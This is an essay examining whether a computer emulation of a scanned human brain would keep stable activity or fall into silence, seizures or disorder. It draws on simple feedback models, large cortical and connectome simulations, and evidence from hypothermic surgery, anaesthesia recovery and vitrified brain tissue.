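The strength of the argument against a copy of an adult brain depends on which details the scan misses. Suppose one region of a person's brain has unusually excitable neurons, and development has compensated by giving them unusually weak excitatory synapses. A scan that records both facts preserves the balance. If the scan records only the synapses and the builders assume average excitability, the region will be too quiet, even though every recorded value is correct. More data about one part of the brain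 could even make the model worse if the matching data about another part were missing.

### Where the parts of the argument come from

The neurophysiologist William Calvin comes closest to stating the conclusion in *Cum gandeste creierul* (the Romanian edition of his 1996 book *How Brains Think*), where he thinks a brain copied into a computer is unlikely to work well. Even if neuroscientists could read out all the information in a brain and load it into a machine, he expects that dementia, psychosis and seizures would be all too likely. ("Seizures" translates the Romanian *comoții*, which is less specific.) The only exception he allows is a machine whose circuits are very well tuned and stay that way. He adds that a copy trapped in obsessions and compulsions could suffer for ever, because its confinement would no longer end with a human lifespan.

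The worry about tuning fits Calvin's theory of thought. He proposes that patterns of firing in the cortex copy themselves, vary and compete for space, much as organisms do in evolution, but within milliseconds to minutes. In his account, something has to steer these competitions so that they neither stagnate nor lead to psychosis. He compares this steering to El Niño's influence on weather around the world, so he isn't describing a controller in one place. If he is right, an emulated brain could have every local circuit nearly correct and still lose the overall balance.

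Calvin offers the prediction as his own judgement and cites no experiments for it. He predicts runaway activity and disordered thought, and also slow deterioration, since he mentions "dementia" and says the circuits must stay tuned. He doesn't claim that only development can tune them, and he is optimistic about machines designed on the brain's principles, a form of brain-systems simulation, partly because their designers could make them reprogrammable in case problems arose. People could edit an emulation's software too, though they would have less idea what to change.

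In *The empty brain* (2016), the psychologist Robert Epstein imagines taking a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons and simulating their state on a computer. The resulting pattern, he writes, "would mean nothing outside the body of the brain that produced it". He adds that a computer can keep a file unchanged with the power off, but a brain keeps a person's intellect only while it is alive. He also reports a suggestion by the neurobiologist Steven Rose that a snapshot might be meaningless without the owner's entire life history, perhaps including the society in which they grew up.

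Epstein spends most of his essay arguing that brains do not process information or store memories. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) disputes this, but the case for emulation doesn't depend on who is right. A physicist commenting on the New Atlantis post pointed out that a computer can simulate a jet engine even though a jet engine isn't a computer. Epstein himself says that learning a song changes the brain in an orderly way that lets the person sing it later. If that change is physical, an emulation that reproduced it should be able to sing the song too, whether or not anyone calls the change a memory.

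The claim about the missing switch is more relevant, though Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, which had temporarily stopped their brain activity. Rose's suggestion confuses interpreting a brain with emulating it. A scientist might need to know the owner's history to interpret a pattern of connections, but that history affects how the brain works now only through the physical traces it left, which the scan is supposed to record. The objection still applies if the scan misses some of those traces, so it depends on the premise about scans.

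In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), the biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that a brain develops by selection. During growth, cells migrate, branch and die partly by chance, which produces a large and varied stock of neuronal groups. Experience then strengthens the useful groups, while signals exchanged between brain areas coordinate their activity. On this theory, no set of instructions specifies a brain's wiring in advance, and even identical twins have differently wired brains. This is largely why Edelman rejected the comparison of brains with programmed computers.

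The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a related argument in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026). The genome contains no map of the brain and doesn't encode the strengths of synapses. It specifies proteins and constrains development. In many computer models, synaptic strengths are parameters that the modeller sets and the program doesn't change, whereas in a brain nobody sets them and the brain's own processes keep changing them. Brette argues that calling them parameters implies a distinction between program and computer that doesn't exist in the brain.

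Both accounts give strong reasons to doubt that one could build an adult brain from a genome, or from averages, and expect its parts to fit. Brette's point is also an objection to any emulation that holds its synapses fixed. Neither account rules out a good copy of a brain that has already developed, and the copy's software could let the synaptic strengths keep changing. Edelman's own research also suggests a way to meet the demand for development. He and his colleagues built robots with simulated nervous systems that learned to sort objects by moving around and sampling them. These systems were far simpler than an infant's brain, but their simulated connections became useful through experience.

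### Shores on emergence, analogue computation and noise

The philosopher Corry Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepts much more of the case for emulation than Epstein does. He agrees that a mind emerges from the computational activity of its physical parts and that silicon could support one. He then examines three ways the roadmap's plan might still go wrong.

On emergence, Shores questions the roadmap's assumption that builders need only low-level data and the local rules by which a brain changes from moment to moment. He compares this to simulating a swarm of gnats. If a programmer gets each gnat's behaviour right, including its responses to other gnats, the swarm's smooth collective motion should appear without being programmed. But he thinks a theory by the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg could be a problem for this assumption. Feinberg holds that no level of the brain rises above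 the rest. When someone recognises their grandmother, the neurons that respond to lines, to shapes and to her in particular all have to work together. Shores infers that programmers might have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones.

This doesn't follow from Feinberg's theory. Neurons cooperate by sending signals along connections, so a model with the right connections and responses would reproduce the cooperation, just as the simulated gnats would form a swarm. The roadmap's assumption would fail only if the mind acted on neurons in some way the local rules left out. Shores discusses such theories, including one that compares the mind to a magnetic field around the brain. An actual field poses no special problem, since physicists can calculate it from its sources and include its effects in the model.

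The doubt about analogue computation arises because digital computers represent quantities by separate values, while many quantities in the brain vary continuously. A spike is all-or-nothing, but the interval between two spikes, a neuron's firing threshold and the strength of a synapse can each take any value. Shores cites the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann's argument that an ideal analogue machine could compute things that no digital computer can. He also wonders whether a digital emulation of a music lover could share the original's preference for analogue recordings.

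Sandberg and Bostrom answer with what Shores calls the argument from noise. Physical devices are never exact. Heat, unreliable synapses and stray electrical activity continually disturb a neuron, so the brain can't make use of differences much smaller than those disturbances. A digital model only needs steps finer than the noise. If it stores a quantity with M bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error is roughly:

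20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) ≈ 6M decibels

A neuron's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts. Sixteen bits divide that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical field at tens of microvolts. A programmer could also use more bits to get finer steps. Rounding errors that small could still make an emulation diverge from the original brain, but the brain's own noise also causes divergence. Sandberg and Bostrom rate analogue computation as very unlikely to be necessary, but say it would be a profound problem if it were.

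Shores replies with an "argument for noise". He cites work by A. F. Murray on electronic neural networks, in which analogue noise helped the networks learn because being slightly wrong let them try new connection strengths. He also discusses research suggesting that variable firing helps the brain judge how uncertain it is, and that randomness contributes to creativity. He concludes that the continuous variation of analogue noise is necessary for emulation.

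The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that an emulation may need noise. Sandberg and Bostrom agree, and add that noise can help a sensory system detect a faint signal. They propose generating the noise with a pseudorandom program that takes a very long time to repeat, or with a physical device that draws on quantum events. Shores would have to show that a brain would work differently with such noise than with continuous noise, even when the steps are smaller than anything its neurons respond to, and none of his examples shows this.

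His remaining doubt is that the brain's randomness may be too wild to imitate. He cites findings that neural activity contains 1/f noise, whose power is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations carry more power than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts and each event influences later ones at unpredictable intervals. Its variance is infinite, so the average squared deviation never converges, however many measurements one takes.

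Wild randomness is easy to generate, even though it is hard to predict. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, the formula x = tan(π(u − ½)) produces values with infinite variance. Programmers can also generate 1/f noise. Its values can follow an ordinary bell curve, so finding 1/f noise in the brain doesn't show that the variance is infinite. A neuron's voltage can't have infinite variance, because it stays within a limited range.

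Shores then suggests that even if engineers did emulate this randomness, their attempt to copy someone may create an entirely different person. He compares the brain to a slot machine. A copy that gave exactly the same results as the original would let its owner predict every payout, and so would lose the unpredictability that matters most about a slot machine. A more faithful copy would produce unpredictable results of its own. An emulated person subject to wild variations might likewise diverge from the original.

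Despite his title, Shores predicts that an emulation would diverge from its original. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but a copy can diverge and still work properly, as a slot machine does when it pays out at different times from its original. He doesn't argue from development, and he doesn't predict silence, seizures or delirium. To show that noise would cause a malfunction, he would need to explain why noise would push a copy out of its working range when the original brain stays within that range despite the same noise.

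## Whether activity in a copied network stays stable

Errors in connection strength are more dangerous to an emulation than random noise because they constantly push activity in the same direction. How dangerous they are depends on how strongly neurons feed activity back to one another and how quickly other processes correct the resulting activity.

### One population exciting itself

Take a single population of neurons that excite one another. Let r be their average firing rate, I the input from outside, and w the recurrent strength, which corresponds to m, the number of further spikes per spike, in the earlier toy calculation. The rate changes as follows:

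τ · dr/dt = −r + w · r + I

The constant τ, say 10 milliseconds, sets how fast the population responds. Activity fades by itself, feedback replaces a fraction w of it, and the input supplies the rest. If w is below 1, the rate settles at:

r = I / (1 − w)

At w = 0.90 activity is ten times the input, and at w = 0.95 it is twenty times. The closer w is to 1, the more an error matters:

| Intended w | Steady rate | If w is 2 per cent too low | If w is 2 per cent too high |
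|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 × I | 1.96 × I | 2.04 × I |
| 0.90 | 10 × I | 8.5 × I | 12.2 × I |
| 0.95 | 20 × I | 14.5 × I | 32.3 × I |
| 0.99 | 100 × I | 33.6 × I | No steady rate |

At w = 1.02, activity doubles about every 0.35 seconds, and in the equation this growth has no limit. Real neurons need a moment to recover after each spike, so in a brain the growth would stop at some very high firing rate.

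The equation never gives complete silence, but real neurons can fall silent because they have a firing threshold. If weak feedback leaves some neurons below that threshold, the neurons they normally excite also receive less input, and whole layers can fall silent.

Inhibition changes the calculation. Suppose inhibitory neurons follow the excitatory ones without delay, so that the feedback is an excitatory strength minus an inhibitory one:

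r = I / (1 − w_E + w_I)

If w_E is 5 and w_I is 4.05, the net feedback is 0.95. Making the excitatory synapses 5 per cent too strong raises it to 1.20, and activity runs away. If w_I is 14 instead, the same error changes the firing rate by less than 3 per cent. A network therefore tolerates errors in synaptic strength better when inhibition clearly outweighs excitation.

Robust networks of this kind need little fine-tuning. *Randomness with constraints* describes randomly wired models with balanced excitation and inhibition that, without any tuning, reproduced the selectivity and correlations of cells in the mouse cortex. This is good evidence that lifelike activity doesn't require every connection to be right, though it is no evidence that a random network could remember anything or think.

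### How fast a correction has to be

Homeostatic regulation can also bring feedback back into range. A simple version lowers w when activity is above a target rate r₀ and raises it when activity is below:

T · dw/dt = 1 − r/r₀

The constant T sets how slowly the rule acts. Suppose the network starts at its target rate, but the builders have set w to 1.02 by mistake. Activity grows with a time constant G = τ/(w − 1), which is half a second. Let H be the time the rule would need to bring w down to 1 if activity stayed at twice the target. Leaving out the outside input, the peak activity p, as a multiple of the target, satisfies:

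p − 1 − ln p = H / 2G

| Correction time H | Peak activity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.5 times the target |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.4 times |
| 10 seconds | 14 times |
| 1 minute | 65 times |
| 1 hour | About 3,600 times, far more than neurons can reach |

The correction therefore has to be about as fast as the runaway, or faster. A slow rule eventually lowers w, but only after something like a seizure, and then it overshoots. By the time activity has fallen back to the target, w has dropped to 0.98, so activity keeps falling and the network may swing from runaway to near-silence. Outside input damps these swings.

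Some homeostatic processes in the brain are far too slow to stop runaway activity. When Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured cortical neurons in 1998, the neurons strengthened their excitatory synapses over about two days. This process, called synaptic scaling, can keep a working network's activity from drifting out of range, but it could not stabilize a network that starts with w above 1. That requires faster processes, such as inhibition, which responds within milliseconds. Many neurons also become harder to excite after firing for a while, and many synapses weaken briefly when they release transmitter faster than they can replace it.

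Slow rules can still help to build a stable network. *Automatic Generation of Connectivity for Large-Scale Neuronal Network Models through Structural Plasticity* describes a model of a piece of cortex with eight populations of neurons. Each neuron gains connections if it is too quiet and loses them if it is too active. The number of connections rose quickly in every layer during the first 20 to 30 simulated seconds, then activity approached its target more smoothly. The network took about 700 simulated seconds to settle, which required 24 hours of computing on 600 processor cores. The modellers also had to tune the rule itself, by choosing growth settings that lead to stable connections.

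### A macaque cortex that was too quiet, then too active

Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, found both silence and runaway activity in one model. The model covers the 32 vision-related areas in one hemisphere of a macaque's cortex, each represented by one square millimetre of tissue. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* gives its size as about 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses. The connections are based on anatomical studies of many animals, and random spikes replace input from the rest of the brain.

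When the model's connections were based on anatomical data, excitatory neurons in layer 5 of the cortex fired 0.09 times a second on average. Those in layer 6 fired 0.00002 times a second, or once every 14 hours. Both layers are active in real cortex, so the team increased the outside input to them. An increase of a few per cent sent the model into a state where neurons fired almost as fast as the equations allowed. In the team's mathematical approximation, this happened at an increase of just under 0.8 per cent.

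The model switches abruptly because a neuron's response to input is curved. Its firing rate climbs steeply once the input reaches the threshold, then more gently, so the network can have two steady states, one quiet and one extremely active, with a tipping point between them. Extra input raises activity in the quiet state but also brings the tipping point closer. Inhibition within each area doesn't rule out the extremely active state. Schuecker's team point out that two well-balanced networks can still have one if they excite each other strongly enough.

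They then calculated which connections to change to move the tipping point back. The most effective adjustment changed the average number of incoming connections by only 2.3 per cent, mainly by weakening a loop between two areas at the front of the brain. After four rounds of adjustment, the change had reached 11.3 per cent and 35 of 603 connections had been removed. With these changes, plus more outside input and somewhat weaker inhibition, layers 5 and 6 fired 3.0 and 0.4 times a second, and every population's rate stayed between 0.05 and 30 times a second. An abstract in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) reports that the model also reproduces the range of firing rates in the primary visual cortex and a pattern of shared activity between areas seen in brain scans.

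Most of the changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Connection probabilities within areas changed by 9 per cent on average, while experimental estimates of them vary by about 30 per cent. For layer 5, where much of the instability arose, the anatomical data included only two reconstructed excitatory cells. The same measurements were therefore compatible with near-silence, runaway activity and normal firing.

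This result suggests that a brain assembled from average data would be at serious risk of unstable activity. A good scan of one adult would have smaller errors, though an error of a few per cent in the wrong loop could still matter. The macaque model probably overstates the risk, because it leaves out adaptation, short-term changes in synapses and homeostatic regulation, which Schuecker and colleagues expect to make real cortex more stable. The repair is also evidence against the claim that only development can tune a brain's parts to one another, because the team calculated the changes needed. But they were aiming only for plausible firing rates, which are much easier to reproduce than thinking.

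### Calcium and the rat cortex

Like connection strengths, the calcium in the fluid around neurons can affect whether a network's activity stays stable, because it changes how readily synapses release their transmitters. Henry Markram and colleagues showed this in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). They modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in an area that processes touch, with about 31,000 neurons that had detailed shapes and ion channels.

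With calcium at 2 millimoles per litre, the level typical of experiments on brain slices, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about once a second. At around 1 millimole per litre, close to the level in a living animal, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change.

The switch probably happens because calcium affects excitatory and inhibitory synapses differently. Lowering its concentration from 2 to 1.3 millimoles per litre cut the ratio of excitation to inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. At the high level, stimulating just four fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, set off an all-or-nothing response that spread across all the simulated tissue. At the lower level, the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed local. The team found the same range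 of regimes in 42 versions of the tissue that differed in their cells and connections, so the result doesn't depend on one particular arrangement.

A scan of dead tissue wouldn't show the calcium level of the living brain, but this gap is easy to fill because physiologists can measure the level in living brains. Synapse strengths are harder to determine. Markram's team concluded that published measurements were too low, by a factor of about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones. They had no measurements for most types of connection, so they used averages for broad classes.

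Later versions of the model still need added input to reach a lifelike state. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes a version with 211,712 neurons, most of whose synapses would come from tissue outside the model. The modellers make up for the missing input by injecting fluctuating signals into every cell. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* describes a 2026 version with 163,528 neurons, each given a constant current of about 95 per cent of what it needs to fire. The added input is needed partly because the model covers only a fragment of the brain. An emulation of the whole brain would contain the missing neurons, but their activity would also have to be right.

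### A loop in the fly's sense of smell

The macaque and rat models used inferred wiring, but a network built from an actual connectome can also get stuck in the wrong state. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 neurons. They used the constants from Shiu's fly-brain model without tuning any.

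The simulated fly's smell circuit stayed silent if it started silent. Making the smell receptors fire just five times a second switched on a loop in the antennal lobe, the fly's first smell centre, and the loop kept going after the input stopped. About two-thirds of the Kenyon cells, which the fly needs to learn about odours, then fired whatever the odour. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of them respond to an odour.

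The loop depended on 105 local cells that excite their neighbours. Cutting the strength of their output to 15 per cent brought the response to most odours close to the normal range. The model also misrepresented APL, a large inhibitory neuron on each side of a real fly's brain that keeps the number of active Kenyon cells small. The software that predicts transmitters from microscope images had classified both APL cells as excitatory, so they increased activity in the model.

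Even so, the untuned network guided a simulated fly to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. A network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached 18 per cent. With its senses turned off and its leg commands replayed, the fly reached 2 per cent, so its success depended on feedback from its surroundings. Runaway activity can thus stay within one circuit and damage one ability, here the ability to tell odours apart, while other behaviour seems normal. A human emulation with such a fault might talk normally for some time before anyone noticed what it couldn't do.

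### What a wiring map leaves open

An emulation would be easier to build if many different settings worked equally well. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties gave almost the same rhythm. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, a more recent paper on single neurons, reports that ion channel strengths can vary several-fold between models that fire alike, much as they do between real neurons of the same type.

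Biologists call this degeneracy, which *Variability of Neuronal Responses* distinguishes from redundancy, where identical parts do the same job. Degeneracy helps builders because they don't need to find one exact set of values, but it can also mislead them, because the values have to suit one another. Suppose a circuit works only when two quantities multiply to 4. One animal has 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both are healthy. Their averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit built from the averages fails. In 2002, Marder's group averaged the properties of model neurons that fired in the same pattern and got a neuron that fired in a different one. A brain assembled from average data could fail in the same way.

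A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured this directly in 113 worms. They used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible in the worm's head, and found reliable responses in 1,310.

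The team then compared these responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly, but overall the simulation fit the data worse than simply assigning the average response to every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor. Some signals also travelled between neurons without passing through the connections in the connectome. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet activating it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. Those responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and similar chemicals.

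The connectome may not be the only reason for the poor match. The simulation relied on assumptions about timing and cell properties, any of which could be wrong. The worms also carried so many added genes that they moved much more slowly than normal ones. Randi and colleagues suggest that diffusing neuropeptides may work particularly well in a tiny animal, so a mammal's brain may depend on them less for fast signals. Still, the responses they measured predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the simulation did, which is strong evidence that builders need recordings of neural activity as well as a wiring map.

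An emulation may not need recordings from every neuron. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this with pairs of artificial networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network stands for a real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but different cell and synapse properties learns to reproduce its activity. The shared connections were often not enough to make the two behave alike. When the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matched too. The method can also identify which neurons are most useful to record.

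This is one of the more hopeful results for emulation, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal's brain. But the student starts with a perfect wiring map and its neurons follow the same kind of equations as the teacher's, whereas a brain model would have errors in both. Since several sets of values can fit the same recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend experiments that disturb chosen neurons.

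Requiring a network to perform a task can narrow the possibilities further. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports accurate predictions for individual neurons from a model that combined the visual system's connectome with the requirement that the whole network detect motion. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. An emulation tuned on demanding tasks might therefore work like a healthy brain while its synapses differed more from the original's. That would suit someone who wants a working intelligence, but not someone who wants their memories preserved.

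### One extra spike

A brain can be very sensitive to small disturbances and still work normally. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers. They found that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those caused another 28, five steps would produce more than 17 million spikes. Healthy rats don't have a seizure every time a neuron fires an extra spike, so something must offset the increase. Inhibition is the obvious candidate, because extra excitation also activates inhibitory cells, which prevent spikes elsewhere.

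The extra spike still changes which neurons fire and when. London's team calculated that this amplification makes each neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in ways that carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, since exact spike times would be too unreliable.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested the same sensitivity in Markram's model. They saved the complete state of the simulation, restarted it twice with different random numbers, and compared the neurons' voltages. Within 20 milliseconds, the two runs differed more than half as much as two unrelated runs. In another test, they removed all randomness and added a single spike, and the runs still eventually diverged completely, though activity in both was equally normal. When signals arrived from the thalamus,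 the neurons briefly responded with reliable, millisecond-precise timing despite the chaos in their background activity.

Recordings from live mice support this. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015) found that responses to whisker touches varied less than random firing would, often as little as is theoretically possible. Spike times can be more reliable than London's conclusion suggests, at least just after a touch. In other networks, spike times can vary with little effect on the network's output. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model that computes which causes best explain its input. A little added noise shifted its spikes noticeably but had virtually no effect on its accuracy, and thirty times as much noise made its errors only modestly larger.

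It is therefore not a concern if an emulation's spikes soon differ from the original's, or if noise causes the divergence that Shores expects. An error in w is more serious because it changes the average around which activity varies. To detect a malfunction, testers would have to compare the emulation's firing rates, rhythms and responses to input with the healthy range over many runs.

### Whether a copy would inherit the brain's tolerance

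Living brains tolerate disturbances much larger than a few per cent, so they do not need every value to be exactly right. People usually recover fully from general anaesthesia and high fevers. In electroconvulsive therapy, doctors deliberately cause a seizure, which normally ends by itself within a minute or two. The movement problems of Parkinson's disease typically appear only after a large share of the dopamine cells in the substantia nigra have died.

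One source of this tolerance is that the brain often sends similar signals along several routes. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* reports that mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition have fewer such overlapping routes than healthy mice, and suggests this is why their short-term memory is easier to disrupt.

But brains don't tolerate every disturbance. Drugs that block the main inhibitory receptor can cause a seizure in a healthy brain within minutes, while leaving every connection in place. A disturbance that weakens the brain's correcting processes may be dangerous even if it is much smaller than one the brain can absorb when those processes work. Whether a copy would be as tolerant as its original depends on which of these processes the builders reproduce.

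| Process | Typical speed | How a copy could acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory feedback | Milliseconds | From the wiring, if the builders get the sign and strength of each connection right |
| Neurons becoming harder to excite as they fire | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | From ion channels, which ordinary electron microscopy doesn't identify |
| Synapses weakening briefly with use | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | From measurements of similar synapses in other brains |
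| Synaptic scaling | Hours to days | From a rule and a target rate for each neuron |
| Overlapping routes | Always present | From the wiring |

A good scan of an adult brain would capture its overlapping routes and most of its inhibitory circuits, but the builders would have to program the other processes. Programming them is a large job, but the builders needn't take every detail from the person they are copying. Cells of the same type probably adapt in much the same way in different people, so physiologists could work out the rules by studying other tissue. A brain assembled from average data could use the same rules, but it would depend on them more because it would start further from a working balance.

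Programming the slow processes also carries a risk. If the builders gave a neuron the wrong target rate, homeostatic regulation would push a healthy circuit out of range, and the emulation might deteriorate over days after a good start. Even with the right targets, regulation could restore a neuron's firing rate without restoring what its circuit does. In the simulation whose neurons grew and removed connections, the wiring kept changing even as activity approached its target. An emulation that corrected itself this way could end up with normal activity but none of the connections that had held its memories. Synaptic scaling is safer in this respect because it multiplies the strengths of all of a neuron's excitatory synapses by roughly the same factor, which preserves their relative strengths. For the same reason, it can't fix an error that affects only some of them.

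## Restarting a brain from a scan, without its body

Scanning destroys the brain's running state, including the calcium inside its neurons and the transmitter ready for release at its synapses, so an emulation needs a starting state as well as the right connections. Sandberg and Bostrom think the emulation would probably lose its memory of the time just before the scan, because the brain may hold some information, such as the contents of working memory, only as ongoing activity. Doctors and biologists have stopped brains, or pieces of brain, and observed what came back, which provides evidence on whether more would be lost.

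### Brains silenced by cold

Surgeons who repair the aortic arch, where the arteries to the brain branch off, sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation. They cool the patient first because a cold brain needs less oxygen. Some teams also monitor the brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. EEG activity usually stops at 15 to 18 °C, according to *Recommendations for Haemodynamic and Neurological Monitoring*, but the temperature varies between patients. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that at least three-quarters of patients still show activity at 20 °C, and that in one study they had to be cooled to 12.7 °C before it stopped in more than 95 per cent of them.

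*Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* describes how the EEG gradually returns to its earlier continuity when surgeons restore the circulation and warm the patient. Nobody has to restore the old pattern of firing. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a 2018 study by Stewart and colleagues, whose patients had this kind of surgery, 77 per cent of them at 20 °C or below. Their long-term survival and quality of life were similar to those of people who had coronary surgery without circulatory arrest. Quality of life is a crude measure, but it would hardly have looked normal if the patients had lost their personalities or most of their memories.

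Some patients do come to harm. *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke* reports that the risk of stroke and death may rise once the circulation has stopped for more than 30 to 40 minutes. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* reports that adults are more likely to suffer confusion or a stroke if their continuous EEG returns only at a higher temperature, apparently because the operation has injured the brain. Lack of oxygen can explain such injuries even if losing the pattern of brain activity does no harm, and an emulation doesn't need oxygen.

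A silent EEG doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped, since scalp electrodes detect only the pooled activity of many cells. Molecules also keep moving at 15 °C. The surgical evidence therefore shows that memory and personality survive a long break in large-scale electrical activity, but not that they would survive the loss of everything a scan leaves out.

### Waking from deep anaesthesia

A restarted brain might settle into the wrong kind of activity. *Weakly Correlated Local Cortical State Switches under Anesthesia* points out that complex systems often change their behaviour permanently after a large disturbance, so it is surprising that people wake so reliably from anaesthesia.

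Hudson, Calderon and colleagues (2014), in *Recovery of consciousness is mediated by a network of discrete metastable activity states*, studied how six rats recovered from anaesthesia. They gave each rat enough of the anaesthetic isoflurane to cause burst suppression, in which bursts of slow waves alternate with electrical silence. They then lowered the dose in steps, waiting at least an hour at each, until the rat moved. They recorded from electrodes in two areas of cortex and in the thalamus, and measured how much of the activity there occurred at each frequency.

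If a brain wandered at random through its possible patterns of activity, it might never reach a waking one. The team simulated this with random steps taken from the recordings, and the simulations didn't reliably reach a waking pattern. The real brains jumped between eight recurring patterns, some of which lasted several minutes, and they often switched while the anesthetic dose stayed the same. Every route from burst suppression to waking passed through the same two patterns, first a particular form of burst suppression and then one dominated by waves of 1 to 4 cycles a second.

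The team used the return of spontaneous movement as a sign of consciousness and didn't test the rats' memory. The rats also differed in how long they spent in each pattern, so the number of patterns may not be eight in other animals or under other anaesthetics.

The result is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that builders wouldn't have to calculate a waking state neuron by neuron. They could start the copy in something like deep anaesthesia, slowly change the simulated chemistry, and let the network reach a waking state by itself. But this works only if the copy has the dynamics that guide a real brain. Hudson's team infer that brains must have some self-tuning mechanism that keeps them from getting trapped, but they don't identify it.

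Injured brains do sometimes get stuck in an unresponsive state. *Scale-Free Functional Connectivity of the Brain Is Maintained in Anesthetized Healthy Participants* compared anaesthetised volunteers with patients who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Brain scans of the volunteers showed a network in which a few regions had very many links, a pattern often taken as a sign of self-organisation, but the patients' networks had lost this pattern. This is only a correlation, but a copy with serious structural errors might resemble the patients more than the volunteers, in which case no choice of starting state would wake it.

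### Hippocampal tissue revived from glass

Vitrification stops a brain's chemistry, which cold and anaesthesia only slow. Biologists replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze, then cool the tissue so fast that it turns to glass without forming ice crystals. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of adult mouse hippocampus 0.35 millimetres thick. They cooled the slices to −196 °C, stored them for ten minutes to seven days, warmed them at about 80 °C a second and washed out the antifreeze.

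The neurons resumed signalling to one another, and spontaneous synaptic events were as frequent as in fresh slices. The team also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation, which most neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory.

| Measurement | Fresh slices | After vitrification |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage of neurons in region CA1 | −74.7 millivolts | −74.8 millivolts |
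| Oxygen use at rest, in picomoles a minute | 173 | 131 |
| Response after potentiation, CA1 synapses | 158% of baseline | 138% |
| Response after potentiation, dentate gyrus synapses | 125% of baseline | 148% |

Slices soaked in antifreeze but never vitrified used 135 picomoles of oxygen a minute, so nearly all the damage to metabolism came from the antifreeze rather than from vitrification. The lower figure for potentiation in CA1 is not statistically significant, but the comparison of eight fresh slices with seven vitrified ones was too small to rule out a real loss. CA1 neurons also became harder to excite, and their synapses showed less of the brief strengthening that normally follows a rapid series of signals. The team saw no sign of seizure-like activity.

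They then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them at −140 °C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The team cut those brains into slices for testing and found normal potentiation in the dentate gyrus and a normal balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals. The experiment did not revive any mice. Slices naturally deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours, so nobody knows how the tissue would have fared later. The team also did not test whether it still held a memory. German told Science Focus, in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, that the study is "a proof of principle in neural cryobiology".

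Human brain cells have also recovered from vitrification, with a different method that biologists adapted from one for egg cells and early embryos. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports that, after rewarming, small clumps of lab-grown human cortical tissue had electrical activity similar to that of untreated clumps. Preliminary evidence suggests the clumps can be stored for over a year.

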